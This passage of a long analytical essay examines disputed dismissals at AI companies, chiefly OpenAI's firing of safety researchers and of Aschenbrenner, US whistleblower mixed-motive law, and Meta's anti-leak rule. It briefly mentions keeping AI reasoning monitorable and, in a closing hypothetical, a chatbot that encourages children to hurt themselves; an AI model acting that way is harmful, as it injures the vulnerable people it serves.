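|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally and gave no details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the company's policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
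| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also reported finding a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, a Reuters report. OpenAI denied ever having fired anyone for raising concerns.

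The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not describe any specific violation in these statements.

If OpenAI is right that the breach goes beyond the letter, the letter could be accurate without addressing the charge. But the three cannot answer a charge that nobody has specified. A company has good reason not to describe a leaked secret in public, since that would repeat the leak, but it could still name the policy, the date and the general kind of information.

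### The Signal chats

A later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, said OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) named Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, as the person they had been messaging. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that the chats were set to delete messages automatically.

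Any OpenAI researcher would know model designs are secret, and a rival could copy them. If the company can show that the three sent such designs to Greenblatt without permission, its case against them is far stronger than the one against Aschenbrenner.

Leakers use settings that delete messages to hide what they have sent, but many people who care about security use them for ordinary conversations, so using one does not show that someone leaked a secret. Deletion also destroys the best evidence of whether the researchers disclosed a secret, so neither they nor OpenAI can use the messages to prove their case. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, shared a Google Doc from his work account, so OpenAI could read exactly what he had sent.

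Constantin reported that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak probably does not mean this literally, since he was METR's technical contact while it studied internal records with OpenAI's permission, and he would have had to discuss non-public matters. He presumably means that he told METR nothing it was not allowed to know.

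### What the letter answers

Korbak and two colleagues firmly denied being the source for an article The Information published on 1 September about security concerns over a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's latest model. They wrote that they did not know who the source was, and that the article had harmed their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and some new designs could make that harder. It is reasonable to argue that they had no motive to leak, but the argument depends on their own description of their aims.

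The researchers were more careful in describing their contacts with outsiders. They wrote that they did not "believe" they had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies of the time. These are judgements about where the limits were, so OpenAI could accept all the facts in the letter and still think the researchers had exceeded those limits.

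Like Aschenbrenner, Balesni removed sensitive details himself before sharing material. His work on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and regularly checked in with his managers. That makes it harder to accuse him of acting without the company's knowledge, but it does not establish that a manager read or approved each document, so OpenAI could still object to something he failed to remove.

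Korbak's case depends more on what METR had permission to know. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, so he was talking to an authorised organisation. He could still have leaked by giving it information unrelated to the hack, or information that OpenAI had decided to withhold. Likewise, Redwood's permission to examine records of the hack would not by itself have allowed Greenblatt to receive model designs in private messages.

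An AI company can control what its evaluators learn by deciding what its employees may tell them. Nolan made the related point that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An evaluator cannot be very independent if the company can dismiss its main contact for answering too fully. But a company cannot let employees send any secret they like to a safety organisation just because the recipient means well, since the information could leak again through the organisation's staff or computer systems.

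Clear written rules would help with both problems, but the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI had them. The company called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that internal policies "were being developed in real time". Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had a clear general policy on secrets but no settled procedure for a joint investigation. Korbak might then have known that he could not disclose model designs, but not how freely he could discuss the hack.

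The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. This agreement is slightly at odds with the claim that the policies were already clear, though the company may just be willing to explain them better.

Korbak and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had dismissed them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. They did not name colleagues who had done the same and kept their jobs, understandably, because naming them might put those jobs at risk. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how it treated employees who did similar things. It may have had a legitimate reason to become stricter. Free Press Journal reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging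 an executive meeting room, though nothing public links the three researchers to that case. A company may tighten its rules after a security scare, but it should tell its staff about the new rules before punishing anyone under them.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, which would not be a leak because it involves reading information rather than sharing it. Her dismissal could still be fair if she had deliberately read private messages, but an employer would have to justify it on that ground.

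According to the letter, the executive's inbox was combined with hers without showing whose email was whose. She could not remove the access or log out herself. When she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove the access.

If this account is accurate, Wang did roughly what a sensible security policy would require. Much of it should be easy to check, because IT requests, email logs and her message to the executive would all be timestamped. OpenAI has not released such records or publicly disputed the details. Its remark about a breach beyond the letter may mean it accuses her of something else.

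The three also mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo". They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they thought the rumours rested on a mistaken assumption. Passing a confidential board memo to an outsider would be a much clearer leak than an accidental click, but the rumours are not evidence that any of them did so.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three dismissed employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reported that they asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied, and no lawsuit over the dismissals is publicly known.

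Several of the lawmakers' questions would help settle whether there was a leak, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. Knowing who had shared similar information and kept their jobs would be just as useful, because a list of dismissals cannot show whether OpenAI enforced its rules evenly.

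Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer such a letter. Casar had received a reply to an earlier letter on 31 August, but the lawmakers complained that it did not mention warnings that two employees gave before the Hugging Face hack. Those employees had reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

### Two variations on the preparedness document

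Suppose Aschenbrenner had sent the same redacted text to a journalist. Most people would think this was worse, although the content would be identical. His defence about authorisation would be weaker, because he could no longer say he was following a common practice of asking outside researchers for feedback, and he could hardly claim not to know that OpenAI would object. But he would clearly have leaked the planning line only if it was confidential. Otherwise, he would not have leaked anything, though he might have broken a separate rule against talking to the press.

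Suppose he had kept the reference to the computing cluster and sent the unredacted text to an evaluator that OpenAI had approved to review its plans for AGI. He would have disclosed more sensitive information than he actually did, but it would not have been a leak, because the evaluator had permission to receive it. If OpenAI had approved the evaluator only to investigate a hack, that permission would probably not have covered information about a future cluster, and whether he deserved dismissal would depend on whether OpenAI had made the limit clear to him.

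## What it would mean for the security memo to be the real cause

Aschenbrenner calls the security memo a major reason for his dismissal, while OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to it. Whether these statements contradict each other depends on what kind of cause each side has in mind.

### Four claims about the cause

People who call the memo the "real reason" may mean that it was the only cause, so that nothing else Aschenbrenner did made any difference.

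They may instead mean that the memo was a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. An outcome can have several but-for causes. If a car with bald tyres skids off an icy bend, the tyres and the ice are both but-for causes if changing either one would have prevented the crash.

A weaker claim is that the memo was a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the outcome, even if the outcome didn't depend on it. Suppose three managers vote on whether to dismiss an employee, and two votes are enough. All three vote yes, one of them only because the employee had complained. The complaint contributed to the decision, but the employee would have lost his job even without it.

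Finally, people may mean that the leak charge was a pretext, a stated reason that is not the employer's actual reason for the dismissal. The charge can still be true, because an employer may punish a breach it would normally ignore when it wants to remove someone for another reason.

| Claim | If he had never sent the memo to the board | Role of the leak charge |
|---|---|---|
| The memo was the only cause | He would have kept his job | None |
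| The memo was a but-for cause | He would have kept his job, perhaps with a warning | May have been sincere, and also necessary |
| The memo was a contributing factor | He might have lost his job anyway | May have been sincere, and even sufficient |
| The leak charge was a pretext | Depends on OpenAI's actual reason | A cover for that reason |

Evidence that the leak charge was a pretext does not necessarily show that the memo was the real cause. OpenAI could have used the charge to remove someone it saw as an opponent of Altman, and the memo might have been irrelevant. Even if OpenAI sincerely believed that Aschenbrenner had leaked, it might not have fired him without the memo.

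### What Aschenbrenner claims

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that his penalty was "a firing and not a warning" because of the HR warning he had received over the memo. On this account, the memo was a but-for cause of his dismissal, but so was the preparedness document, since OpenAI had known about the memo for months without firing him. If his account is right, the memo was not the only cause, and the leak charge need not have been a pretext.

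Some reports made the claim broader or vaguer. Transformer's headline made the memo sound like the only cause, while its text called the episode a contributing factor, which is slightly weaker than his own claim. NDTV reported that OpenAI had explicitly told him the leaked document was the reason for his dismissal, then quoted his words about the security memo as if they supported this.

According to The Star, Aschenbrenner also argued that his dismissal was politically motivated. This suggests OpenAI's real objection was to his position in the company's internal disputes, and that the leak charge was at least partly a pretext. He told Patel that he and the company had begun to diverge on important issues, and that OpenAI could reasonably have parted with him because it no longer trusted him to "toe the company line".

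OpenAI could have fired him over the memo and also lied about the leak, but each claim makes the other harder to prove. The main evidence that the memo mattered is what OpenAI allegedly told him when it fired him. If the company was hiding its real reason, it may have mentioned the HR warning as part of the pretext, because citing an earlier warning makes a dismissal look fair. Someone who thinks OpenAI lied about the leak therefore can't simply trust what it said about the memo.

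### Whether both sides can be telling the truth

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that "this" did not lead to his separation. "This" could mean the concerns or his raising them with the board. If she meant only the concerns, her statement could be true even if OpenAI had warned him for going to the board and later counted that warning against him.

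His own account partly supports this reading. Company leaders had already seen the memo, and HR warned him only after board members received it, so the choice of recipients seems to have mattered more than the contents. But the HR representative's alleged remark about racism was an objection to the contents.

The spokesperson may also have used "lead to" to mean "trigger." OpenAI could then say that the leak investigation led to the dismissal and that the earlier warning affected only the penalty. This is defensible as ordinary English but misleading, because the penalty was the dismissal. Or the spokesperson may not have known what Aschenbrenner was told in a private meeting three months earlier.

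OpenAI made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it said that its dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It added that its work required "a high degree of trust", Chan reported. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him, according to Forlini. Loss of trust is a difficult reason to assess because a manager may stop trusting an employee for leaking a secret or for telling the directors something the manager wanted to keep from them.

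### When the channel is the company's own board

An employer can welcome a report about faulty brakes and still discipline the employee for shouting it at customers. Separating a concern from the way someone raised it works less well when the offence was telling the board.

A board exists to supervise management, and it cannot do so if managers control everything it hears. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious risks.

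An employee who thinks management is neglecting security also gains little by telling management again. Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he warned leaders, they called security their top priority but did not prioritise it when that required serious resources. If that is right, the board was the only place left inside OpenAI where raising his concern could have had an effect, and the company would have punished him for raising it there.

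He also said leadership was unhappy because the board had apparently pressed them about security. In that case, managers were objecting to the memo because it had influenced the board, and his manners would have been irrelevant.

An employer could reply that it is entitled to regulate how employees communicate, even with the board. A company with hundreds of employees cannot have all of them writing to directors whenever they disagree with a manager. Directors have limited time and may act on a complaint before hearing the other side. A memo describing security weaknesses is also sensitive, so a company has good reason to limit the number of copies.

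Even OpenAI's critics accept some rules about where employees take their concerns. In the June 2024 open letter that Achiam criticised, reprinted by thezvi, current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to raise concerns about risk publicly. They agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reaching its board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should try that first. But OpenAI allegedly treated going to the board as an offence.

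A rule about how employees may contact directors is fair only if the company announces it in advance and leaves another workable way to reach them. Nobody has produced a 2023 OpenAI rule against writing to board members, and the company announced its anonymous hotline only in March 2024. It would also help to know which directors received the memo. Sutskever was on the board and co-led Aschenbrenner's team from July 2023, so sending him the memo might have followed the normal chain of command. Choosing two directors likely to oppose Altman would look more like lobbying.

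On the public evidence, the argument about the board is stronger than the reply to it. OpenAI could fairly have asked Aschenbrenner to raise his concerns another way next time. A formal warning was harsh if the company had no rule against what he did. It was harsher still to use that warning months later to dismiss him for something that would otherwise have earned another reprimand.

### How US law handles mixed motives

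Courts often face employers who had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a dismissal. Lawyers call these mixed-motive cases.

An older method, from the 1973 US Supreme Court case *McDonnell Douglas*, does not suit them well. The employee first presents basic evidence of retaliation, and the employer then offers a legitimate reason for the dismissal. To win, the employee must prove that this reason was a pretext. The method assumes that a dismissal has one true reason, which the court must find.

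California's legislature adopted a different method for whistleblower cases in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code has two steps:

1. The employee must show that it is more likely than not that his protected activity was a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

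Clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, which California courts describe as requiring a high probability. Some courts kept using the older method until the California Supreme Court settled the matter in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Kruger.

Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Southern California. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that shops would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG eventually stopped the practice. But Lawson had been missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him after he failed to meet the goals of an improvement plan. The federal trial court ruled against him because he had not shown that PPG was using his poor performance as a pretext.

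The California Supreme Court held that Lawson did not have to prove pretext before trial. Kruger explained that an employer can have both a genuine and a retaliatory reason for a dismissal, and that the employee passes the first step if the retaliatory reason contributed. Requiring that proof would have made employees show that retaliation was in effect the only factor. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

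The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 sets a similar two-step test for employees who report fraud at publicly traded companies. OpenAI was privately held in 2024, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) helps explain what such a test requires. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

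In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that an employee does not need to prove "retaliatory intent", which it took to mean something like hostility. JD Supra gives the example of an employer that fires a whistleblower because it believes he would be happier in a job with fewer regulations. The employer means well, but the whistleblower's report still contributed to the dismissal.

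*Murray* does not automatically apply in California. In *Lawson*, the court agreed with PPG that section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent, though it did not define the term. The two decisions may differ less than they seem to. The Supreme Court said that under the federal law, an employee needs no proof of intent beyond showing that the report was a contributing factor. A California court could likewise find intent whenever an employer knowingly punishes someone for a protected report, even without hostility.

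Judges also disagree about how much a factor must influence a dismissal to count as contributing to it. When Murray's case returned to the Second Circuit appeals court, UBS objected that the trial judge had let the jury count anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The court agreed in February 2025 and threw out the verdict again, costing Murray an award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It held that a contributing factor must cause or help cause the dismissal.

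Murray appealed again. His *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight federal appeals courts that had adopted the looser definition. UBS's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) replied that the Supreme Court had already described a contributing factor as one with "a share in bringing about" the employer's action. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, so the disagreement remains (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The opinion in *Lawson* quotes the looser definition with apparent approval, which suggests that California courts would be more generous to employees than the Second Circuit.

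### Aschenbrenner's case under section 1102.6

If California law protected Aschenbrenner when he sent the memo to board members, he would first have to show that the memo was more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal.

His best evidence would be his own testimony about what OpenAI told him. If a court believed that a company representative had said the HR warning made the difference, he would pass this step under either definition, because the warning would have directly affected the penalty. If not, he would need the HR warning itself and evidence that the people who fired him had considered it.

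OpenAI might answer that it punished him only for going outside the chain of command. That could make both sides' public statements true, but it would probably not help in court. If the law protects reporting to the board, OpenAI could not lawfully punish him for sending the memo there. It also could not rely on the HR warning as a separate reason, because the warning would itself have been punishment for protected activity.

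OpenAI would then have to show that it would have fired him anyway. The Supreme Court's version of this test, in *Murray*, compares the whistleblower with an otherwise identical employee who made no report. Here that employee would be a researcher who also sent the preparedness document to three outsiders, forgot their names when a lawyer asked, and discussed government control of AGI with a think tank, but had never written to the board and had no warning on file.

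According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI has already said that researcher would have received a warning. The alleged statement would therefore help Aschenbrenner at both steps. Without it, OpenAI would have a better chance, particularly if it could show that it had fired other employees for similar documents or that Aschenbrenner had deliberately misled the investigators.

OpenAI could instead argue that it fired him because its leaders doubted his loyalty after the events of November 2023. Courts generally treat a reason as legitimate if the law does not forbid it, and private employers may usually dismiss people they consider disloyal. The argument could defeat the retaliation claim, but it would contradict what OpenAI told its employees about the leak, and a judge or jury might then doubt the rest of the company's evidence.

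The two standards of proof favour the employee when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 55% chance that the memo contributed to the dismissal, and a 60% chance that OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner anyway. Aschenbrenner would pass the first step, but OpenAI would fail the second because 60% is not a high probability. OpenAI would lose even though the judge thought the memo probably made no difference to the dismissal. A verdict for Aschenbrenner would therefore not prove that the memo was a but-for cause, let alone the only one.

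### Weighing the evidence

The HR warning is good evidence that the memo at least contributed to the dismissal. Managers choosing a penalty normally look at an employee's record, and a formal warning less than a year old would be hard to overlook. This inference relies on Aschenbrenner's word for only one fact, that HR warned him for writing to the board. OpenAI has not denied this, although it had an obvious opportunity in July 2024.

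The claim that OpenAI would not have fired him without the memo needs more support, because it depends on what the company said when it fired him. There is some reason to doubt that OpenAI explicitly linked the firing to the memo, since company lawyers usually tell managers never to link a dismissal to an employee's complaint. But a manager who saw the HR warning as ordinary discipline might not have noticed the risk, and could naturally have said, "You already had a warning, so this time we are dismissing you." The remark is therefore believable, and if OpenAI made it innocently, the company probably took the leak charge seriously too.

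Aschenbrenner had shared the preparedness document more than six months before the investigation, but OpenAI apparently found it only when searching his files. The delay in punishing him would suggest pretext only if managers had known about the document earlier and done nothing. The security memo was also months old by then, which weakens the case that OpenAI fired him out of anger about it.

thezvi thought that if this was the worst OpenAI could find in all of Aschenbrenner's records, the leaking claim was "at best a pretext". The weakness of the charge does suggest that the company was willing to fire him for very little. It doesn't explain why, and the memo is only one of the possible reasons.

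The lawyer's questions about loyalty and the November events fit a political motive better than they fit anger about the memo. Only the question about how much security AGI would need came close to the memo's subject. Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the letter for Altman's return also fits a political motive. He told Patel that the two most senior employees who did not sign were Leike and someone he called Andrej, presumably the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and that both had since left. But both resigned, so their departures do not show that OpenAI was dismissing people who had refused to sign.

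Aschenbrenner was promoted a few months before his dismissal, so poor performance is an unlikely explanation. In this he resembles Murray, whose supervisor had recently given him a strong review, more than Lawson, who was missing his targets. If the promotion came after the HR warning, it also suggests that the memo had not ruined his standing with everyone at OpenAI. But Sutskever, who supported the promotion, had lost his board seat in November. The people who fired Aschenbrenner may never have shared Sutskever's opinion of him.

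He also lost his job just before his first shares were due to vest. OpenAI then offered him the shares in return for signing an exit agreement, which led thezvi to suspect that it had chosen the moment to gain leverage over him. But an employer with doubts of any kind about an employee has a reason to settle them before shares vest, so the timing does not favour one explanation over another.

Two people told Goldman that they had heard Aschenbrenner tell Alexandr Wang of Scale AI how many chips OpenAI owned. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny this. The number would probably be more sensitive than a planning date, so if OpenAI's managers had known about the remark and done nothing, the later leak charge would look much more like a pretext. But Goldman does not report that managers knew.

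Almost all of this evidence comes from Aschenbrenner. The few dozen former colleagues who called his firing insane were, as far as anyone knows, reacting to his description of it. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence against his account, because a company would probably deny it whether or not it was true.

The memo was likely a contributing factor in the dismissal, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. There is a roughly even chance that the dismissal would not have happened without the memo. The leak charge may have been a pretext, but the evidence for that points at least as much to the politics of November 2023 as to the memo.

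### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on trusting Aschenbrenner. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The hypothesis is that he would not have been dismissed without the memo.

The method starts with prior odds, which express how likely the hypothesis seemed before considering the evidence. Prior odds of 1:2 mean it seemed half as likely to be true as false, a probability of 33%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by these ratios gives the new odds.

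How much Aschenbrenner's report of what OpenAI told him about the HR warning counts as evidence depends on how far the reader trusts him. A trusting reader might think there was a 60% chance that he would report such a statement if the memo was a but-for cause, and a 20% chance if it was not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 20 = 3. A sceptical reader might think that a dismissed employee could easily misremember or embellish such a remark, and raise the 20% to 40%, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

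The same reasoning applies to the circumstances he described, such as the questions about loyalty and the weak leak charge. The trusting reader might put the ratio at 60 ÷ 30 = 2, and the sceptical reader at 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2.

| | Trusting reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1:2 | 1:2 |
| Likelihood ratio of the reported statement | 3 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of the circumstances | 2 | 1.2 |
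| Final odds | ½ × 3 × 2 = 3, or 3:1 | ½ × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9, or 0.9:1 |
| Final probability | 75% | 47% |

Both readers have heard the same story and started from the same odds. They disagree about whether the memo was probably decisive only because they discount one party's testimony by different amounts.

Even the trusting reader's 75% may be too high. Multiplying the two ratios assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, but both come from the same man in the same interview. If he exaggerated one, he may well have exaggerated the other. A reader who trusted the reported statement but thought the circumstances added nothing would get odds of 1.5:1, or 60%.

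The result also depends on the reader's prior. A reader who began with even odds would end at 86% if trusting and 64% if sceptical. Someone who has seen many companies punish critics might start at even odds, while someone who has seen many dismissed employees blame their employers might start lower.

### Records that would settle the matter

OpenAI's records could replace most of this guesswork. The most useful would be the HR warning, which should state what Aschenbrenner had done wrong and which rule he had broken. A warning for breaking an established procedure for contacting directors would support the company's distinction between his concern and his conduct, whereas complaints about the memo's views on China would undermine it.

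Aschenbrenner's termination notice, or notes prepared for the meeting at which OpenAI fired him, could show whether the company cited the HR warning. Earlier drafts and messages between the people who made the decision would be better evidence, because they would have been written before anyone needed to defend it. There may be few such records. Korbak says that in 2026 OpenAI gave him its reason orally, not in writing, and the company may have done the same with Aschenbrenner.

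The earliest record of the investigation would help show whether the leak allegation was a pretext. If OpenAI began investigating after learning that a particular secret had reached an outsider, it had an ordinary reason to search Aschenbrenner's files. If someone asked for the search before anyone suspected a leak, thezvi's description of it as a fishing expedition would look accurate.

The best test of whether the memo was a but-for cause would be to compare Aschenbrenner with employees who had shared similar documents and had no earlier warning. If OpenAI fired them too, he would probably have lost his job even without the memo. If it only warned them, his account would be much stronger. Another useful comparison would be with someone whose earlier warning was for something unrelated, such as missing work. If OpenAI fired that person for sharing a similar document, it was probably applying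 a general rule about second offences and not singling out people who wrote to the board.

Aschenbrenner could supply some of the evidence himself by publishing the preparedness document or naming colleagues who saw the HR warning. California gives former employees a right to copies of their performance records and requires employers to keep personnel records for at least three years after someone leaves, so he could probably have obtained the warning if he did not already have it. He may have held back because of his confidentiality obligations.

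A lawsuit could reveal the remaining facts, because both sides would have to hand over relevant documents and witnesses would testify under oath. Aschenbrenner is not known to have filed one. Californians generally have three years to sue for damages over this kind of retaliation, so his deadline would be about April 2027.

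## Meta's rule against leaking, whatever the intent

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops AI models. In February 2025 it said it had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that its policies forbid leaking "no matter the intent". Aschenbrenner defends sharing the preparedness document partly by saying he wanted comments from other researchers, which would be no defence under Meta's rule.

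### The leaked meeting and the warnings

On 30 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke at a meeting for all staff. Meta had changed the format because earlier meetings had leaked. Employees used to vote on questions for Zuckerberg, who answered the most popular ones, and they could comment in a chat during the presentation. Quartz reported that Meta had ended both practices. 404 Media, a technology news site that obtained a recording, described the new system as a poll on questions sent in beforehand, from which the company addressed only the main themes. Meta also skipped questions it thought could be "unproductive" if they leaked, according to The Independent.

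"Everything I say leaks," Zuckerberg told the staff, adding that he would avoid some subjects because discussing them would be "value-destroying". Much of what he did say was already public, including his view that AI might replace software engineers. He also discussed plans to lay off 5% of the company, or about 3,600 people, on 10 February, according to Entrepreneur's *‘There Are Repercussions’*.

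His remarks reached reporters almost at once. Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, then warned employees in a memo that the company would dismiss leakers. He wrote that leaks demoralise teams and waste time, and that Meta had recently dismissed employees who had leaked information and copied sensitive documents out of the company's systems. The memo also leaked, and Heath published it in *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo*, an article in the technology news site The Verge.

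Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, posted a link to The Verge's story about the meeting in an internal group called "Let's Fix Meta". He wrote that he shared employees' sense of loss over the old format, but that the leak showed the change was "the right call".

In the first week of February, Bosworth answered questions from employees, and someone gave The Verge a recording of that session as well. He complained of "a tremendous number of leaks" and said Meta was "making progress on catching people", according to The Verge's *Meta goes to war with leakers*.

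### The dismissals

Meta made the dismissals public on 27 February, when its spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that an investigation had led the company to dismiss roughly 20 people and that "we expect there will be more" (Heath, *Meta is firing about 20 employees for leaking information*). Arnold also said that Meta tells employees about the policy when they join and reminds them periodically. If so, the people it dismissed should have known about the rule.

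Judging by the figures for the February layoffs, Meta had about 72,000 employees, so the 20 it dismissed for leaking were about one in 3,600. They may include the people Rosen had already mentioned in January.

Meta did not say who the employees were, whether any worked on AI, what they had leaked or who had received it. eNCA's *Meta fires employees for leaks amid Zuckerberg's Trump pivot* reported that they had leaked to the media, but Meta said only "outside the company", which could also mean a competitor or a friend.

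Meta also did not explain how it had identified the leakers. A company can check who opened a document, search work devices, or give groups of employees slightly different versions of a text and see which version appears in the press. These methods vary in reliability. If 500 people opened a memo before it leaked, for example, the access log alone cannot show who leaked it. Without knowing which method Meta used, outsiders cannot judge whether it caught the right people.

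Heath linked the investigation to recent stories about internal meetings and unannounced product plans. Nothing public suggests that any of the 20 were dissenting over safety or trying to expose a danger, but Meta disclosed too little for outsiders to rule this out.

None of the 20 is known to have spoken publicly about the dismissal or sued Meta over it. Meta is not known to have announced the further dismissals it predicted, though it may have made some quietly.

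Internal material continued to reach reporters. In late 2025 Reuters published a series on fraudulent advertising, based on internal documents and reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One of the documents was a message that a Meta lobbyist wrote in July 2025, so it must have left the company at least four months after the dismissals. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026), a story about a failed reorganisation, was also based on internal documents. The dismissals did not end the leaks, though there might have been more without them.

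### What "no matter the intent" covers

Meta's policy, as Arnold described it, forbids employees from sharing internal information, whatever their intent. "Intent" could mean an employee's motive, such as money or public safety, or whether the employee meant to share the information at all. Someone who emails a product plan to the wrong address, for example, did not mean to share it with that person. Arnold was probably talking about motive, since people seldom call an accident a leak, but his words could cover both.

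Arnold's statement also leaves open how Meta chooses a penalty. Meta could ignore motive when deciding whether someone leaked and still consider it when deciding whether to dismiss them. He did not say whether it had done so for any of the 20.

The policy is also broad in what it covers. Arnold said it forbids leaking "internal" information, although he described what the employees had shared as "confidential". Internal information may include things that aren't secret, such as a lunch menu, so employees could lose their jobs for sharing trivial details if Meta enforced the wider wording literally.

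### The case for a blanket rule

Employers can find it hard to verify why someone leaked. Almost anyone caught can say he wanted to inform the public, and he may half believe it. People also act from mixed motives. An employee angry about losing a promotion may still be sincerely worried about a product, and an investigator cannot easily tell which feeling made him contact a reporter.

The harm a leak does to the company also doesn't depend on why someone leaked. A competitor that reads about an unannounced product can copy it whether the source was greedy or idealistic. The demoralised teams and wasted time described in Rosen's memo don't depend on motive either. Meta (2026) takes a similar approach to harassment in its code of conduct, which defines it by how others perceive an action and not by what the person intended. But the harassment rule still requires the company to look at the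 action's effect, while the leaking rule, as Arnold stated it, does not require any harm.

A blanket rule can also protect critics from selective punishment. If managers may excuse leaks they consider well meant, they will be tempted to forgive employees whose leaks flatter the company and dismiss those whose leaks embarrass it. A rule that ignores motive makes this harder, provided managers enforce it evenly. Employees also know in advance that good intentions will not excuse a leak.

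The technology blogger John Gruber (2025) defended dismissing leakers, arguing that companies depend on trust between employees. He wrote that nearly every successful, well-run company he knew of fires leakers. This is weak evidence that the practice helps, because badly run companies may fire them too. His point about trust is stronger, since colleagues speak less freely when they expect to read their words in the press. Meta's employees lost their vote on questions partly because of other employees' leaks. But this supports punishing leaks in general, and does not show that a company should ignore why someone leaked.

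### The case against it

A blanket rule treats office gossip, selling secrets to a competitor and warning the public about a dangerous product as the same offence, though they differ in how much harm they do and whether anyone benefits. Anyone who argues that harm does not depend on motive is counting only the company's losses. A fair judgement also has to include any injuries the leak prevented.

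Equal penalties can also encourage worse leaks. An employee who expects to be fired for sending a reporter one paragraph has little more to lose by sending the whole document. Economists call the solution marginal deterrence: making penalties heavier for worse offences, so that someone who has decided to break a rule still has a reason to limit the damage.

Meta's own policies weaken the argument that motives are too hard to verify. *Build Responsibly* (2024), an earlier edition of Meta's code of conduct, promises that the company will not punish employees who report suspected breaches of the law or company policy "in good faith". Good faith usually means honestly believing what one reports, which is easier to judge than all of an employee's reasons for reporting it. But Meta still has to assess the employee's state of mind to apply this promise.

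An employer could also make an exception that depends very little on motive. It could ask whether the information revealed a serious danger, whether the recipient could do something about it, and whether the employee first tried to report it internally and shared only what was necessary. It could answer most of these questions from documents and messages. The law already makes exceptions for some disclosures, whatever a company's policy says.

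### Three employees with the same recording

Suppose an AI company records a meeting at which executives admit that a chatbot has encouraged children to hurt themselves and decide to release it anyway. Three employees each send the full recording to the same journalist. Anna does it for money, Ben because he is annoyed about a cancelled bonus, and Carla to protect children.

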